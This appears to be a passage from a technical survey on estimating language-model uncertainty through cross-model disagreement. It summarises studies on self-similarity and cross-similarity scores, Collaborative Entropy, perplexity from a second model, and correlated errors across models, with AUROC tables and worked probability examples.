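Models from different developers differ in design and data, so no single posterior over weights covers them. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, instead assume that the average forecast of a suitable set of models equals the true answer distribution. They say the models in such a set should cover the plausible answers, should not be near copies of one another, and should be weighted in proportion to their credibility.

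In practice they give every model the same weight and justify this by choosing models of similar size and accuracy. Equal weights can mislead if the set includes two descendants of Llama, because Llama's tendencies then count twice. Equal weights also require the models to be about equally competent, since a weak model's mistakes would otherwise look like uncertainty about a strong model's correct answer.

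Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The models are not a random sample, and their developers train them on much of the same public text. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement will understate epistemic uncertainty if the models share training data or design flaws.

### Similarity to itself and to others

Their method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for models whose weights and probabilities are secret. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent their meanings. Self-similarity is the average similarity between answers from the model under test. Cross-similarity is the average similarity between its answers and those of the models in the comparison set. The scores are then

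aleatoric score = 1 − self-similarity

epistemic score = self-similarity − cross-similarity

total score = 1 − cross-similarity

Suppose a model always dates an event to 1912, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same year and 0 otherwise. The model's self-similarity is 1. If the other models give 1912 half the time, the cross-similarity is 0.5 and the epistemic score is 0.5. If they never give 1912, the score is 1. Repeated samples from the first model would all give 1912 in both cases.

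The epistemic score can be zero even when the model under test is unsure. Like mutual information, it does not detect ignorance that all the models share. If every model guesses evenly among ten years, self-similarity and cross-similarity are both 0.1, so the score is zero. The score is also zero if the model under test is split evenly between two years while all the others are certain of one of them. The total score is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which makes it a more reliable indicator of whether an answer is wrong.

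### Ten samples from one model or two from each of five

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 100 questions from each of ten tasks. They computed the aleatoric score from ten answers by one model and the total score from two answers by each of the five, so both scores used ten answers. They used a larger Llama model to grade the answers as correct or incorrect, and its grades differed from human grades on fewer than 6 of 100 checked answers.

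The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (search-engine questions) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
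| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total score had the highest average on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. The epistemic score alone was close to guessing on six tasks, so it can supplement self-consistency but not replace it. The results for CoQA and translation are less certain because the models got more than 90 per cent of these items right, which leaves between three and nine wrong answers per model.

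Among the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, where the model had repeated itself almost exactly, the wrong answers still had clearly higher epistemic scores than the right ones. This is the most relevant result for confident errors. Earlier systems used a second model only when the first one's answers varied, so they would have missed these errors.

Taking more samples from the same model did not close the gap. On TriviaQA, raising the number of samples from 5 to 20 increased the average AUROC of the aleatoric score from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave a total score with an AUROC of 0.89. The difference was much smaller in the main test on TriviaQA, as the table shows. Comparing a model with copies of itself that had random noise added to their weights also helped less than comparing it with other developers' models.

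Hamidieh and colleagues then tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still too low to flag wrong answers reliably.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

The epistemic score is less useful when several answers are acceptable, as was the three-model ensemble that Tomov and colleagues tested on MAQA*. Two good summaries of the same article can differ, which raises the score on good answers as well as bad ones.

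Across the tasks, the epistemic score worked better where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). Disagreement is useful only if it is concentrated on the wrong answers, which happens when models phrase the right answer alike and make different mistakes. Models that succeed on different questions disagree more, but less of their disagreement is concentrated on wrong answers.

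The gain on GSM8K was only 0.03, even though mathematics problems have one right answer. Hamidieh and colleagues compared the full text of the solutions, so two correct solutions that take different routes probably count as partly dissimilar. The gain also depends on the model's competence. Llama was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, and comparing it with the others made its errors harder to find, lowering its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. On news summaries, the average gain came from the weaker models, while the scores for Llama and Qwen fell slightly.

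### A second opinion or a better-informed one

A second model may be useful because it differs from the first, or just because it is more accurate. If it is more accurate, comparing the two models' answers is closer to grading the first model's answers with an imperfect answer key than to sampling plausible models.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, provide the best evidence on this. One model writes an answer, and a second model reads it without writing anything. The score is the second model's perplexity:

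exp(−(1/T) Σ log p₂(yₜ))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p₂(yₜ) is the probability that the second model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The perplexity is 1 if the second model fully expected every token, and 100 if it gave each one a probability of 0.01.

The experiments used seven open models with up to 8 billion weights. On MMLU exam questions, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The size of the second model's lead in accuracy made no clear difference (rank correlation of 0.12), and the best results came from pairs of similar size but different families. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose with the accuracy gap (correlation of 0.63), averaging 0.78 for pairs with a large gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one.

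Both explanations therefore seem to be right, for different tasks. Choosing among four options may need only a model with different tendencies, while recalling an obscure fact needs a model that has learned it. But with at most 15 pairs per task, the study could have missed a moderate effect on MMLU. The second model was also never less accurate than the first, so the study doesn't show how well a weaker model can detect a stronger one's errors. Hamidieh and colleagues did test this, and found that a single comparison model less than half the size of Mistral 7B still improved the detection of Mistral's errors, although larger models improved it more on TriviaQA.

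When the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first, its perplexity on the first model's answers can perform worse than chance. Mistral and Qwen were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA, and Qwen's perplexity on Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, where 0.5 is chance. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

### Collaborative Entropy

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose a single score for a whole group of models. They sort the answers from all the models into shared groups by meaning, so that each model i has a distribution pᵢ over the same groups. Collaborative Entropy is then

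average of H(pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ||p̄)

where wᵢ is the weight of model i and p̄ is the weighted average of the distributions. With equal weights, this is exactly the decomposition of total entropy described earlier. The second term is the mutual information, and the sum is the semantic entropy of the pooled answers.

Suppose two models answer "1912" with certainty and a third answers "1915" with certainty. The Collaborative Entropy is 0.92 bits, which shows that the models disagree but not which one differs from the others. If we compare each model only with the other two, the epistemic score of Hamidieh and colleagues is 0.5 for each model in the majority and 1 for the third model. Their score is meant for judging whether to trust a particular model, while Collaborative Entropy describes the group, but neither can show that the third model is wrong.

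Sun and colleagues tested the measure on 200 TriviaQA questions. With Llama and Qwen, its AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.670 for the average of the models' separate semantic entropies. With Mistral added, the figures were 0.772 and 0.687. The practical benefit is doubtful, because discarding the most uncertain fifth of the answers raised the three-model group's accuracy from 37.5 to 39.4 per cent whichever score was used.

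The Collaborative Entropy paper proves that its measure is zero exactly when every model puts all its probability on the same meaning, and labels this region "We are very sure." The measure is therefore also zero when all the models are certain of the same wrong answer.

### How often models make the same mistake

All these scores are low when the models agree, so they are less useful the more often different models agree on a wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using results from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* includes a smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions.

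| Models compared | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on HELM, average pair | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on Hugging Face, average pair | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

The chance level for the leaderboards assumes that each model picks a wrong option at random. The GPT-4.1 comparisons account for the models' preferences for particular letters, but each uses only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Opus could be due to chance.

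Models from the same developer share more errors, but using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer, when both were wrong, by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time when both were wrong. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

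More recent tests of leading models also found correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model chose correctly on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that accuracy, this implies that when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different developers were about as correlated with each other (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40).

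Some of this overlap may arise simply because one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, or because the answer key is mistaken and every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong for the same choice. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, including seven on which at least 36 chose the same option. A faulty key could explain some of those seven.

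Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how far two models' shared errors exceed what the appeal of the wrong answers would predict. For each pair, they estimate that appeal using the other 36 models in their sample. On a scale where 0 is the predicted level of shared errors and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged about 0.14 over ten benchmarks. This method can understate how much the models err together, because it counts a misconception that nearly all of them share as a tempting wrong answer.

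They also looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. The fifth of pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts differed most in meaning shared about as many errors as the most similar fifth (0.139 and 0.141). A better measure was how differently two models arrange their text, based on how well a compression program can store their answers together. By this measure, the excess in shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, which is still above zero.

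When models forecast future events, their errors can be correlated because of aleatoric uncertainty as well as shared ignorance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads and make identical errors on every toss.

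### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong options at random, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 per cent. When they agreed, the odds that they were right would be 48 to one. If instead their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they choose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, they are both right on 72 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.2 per cent. The odds are then 10 to one, much lower than with independent errors but still better than the four to one for a single model, which repeated sampling might not improve at all.

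Adding models doesn't necessarily improve the answer, even when some of them are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models the same questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

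A panel of less correlated models is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with five small open models whose errors hardly correlated with those of the leading judges. This raised the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5 per cent of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder set of judgments, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0.

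If two models give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, whatever they were trained on. Agreement between them rules out mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes that both learned from the same sources.

Turning agreement into a probability requires checking how often the agreed answer is right on similar questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of such questions to estimate the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. If 91 per cent of the agreed answers in that set are right, then 91 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next agreed answer of the same kind is right, but agreement does not identify which answers are wrong.
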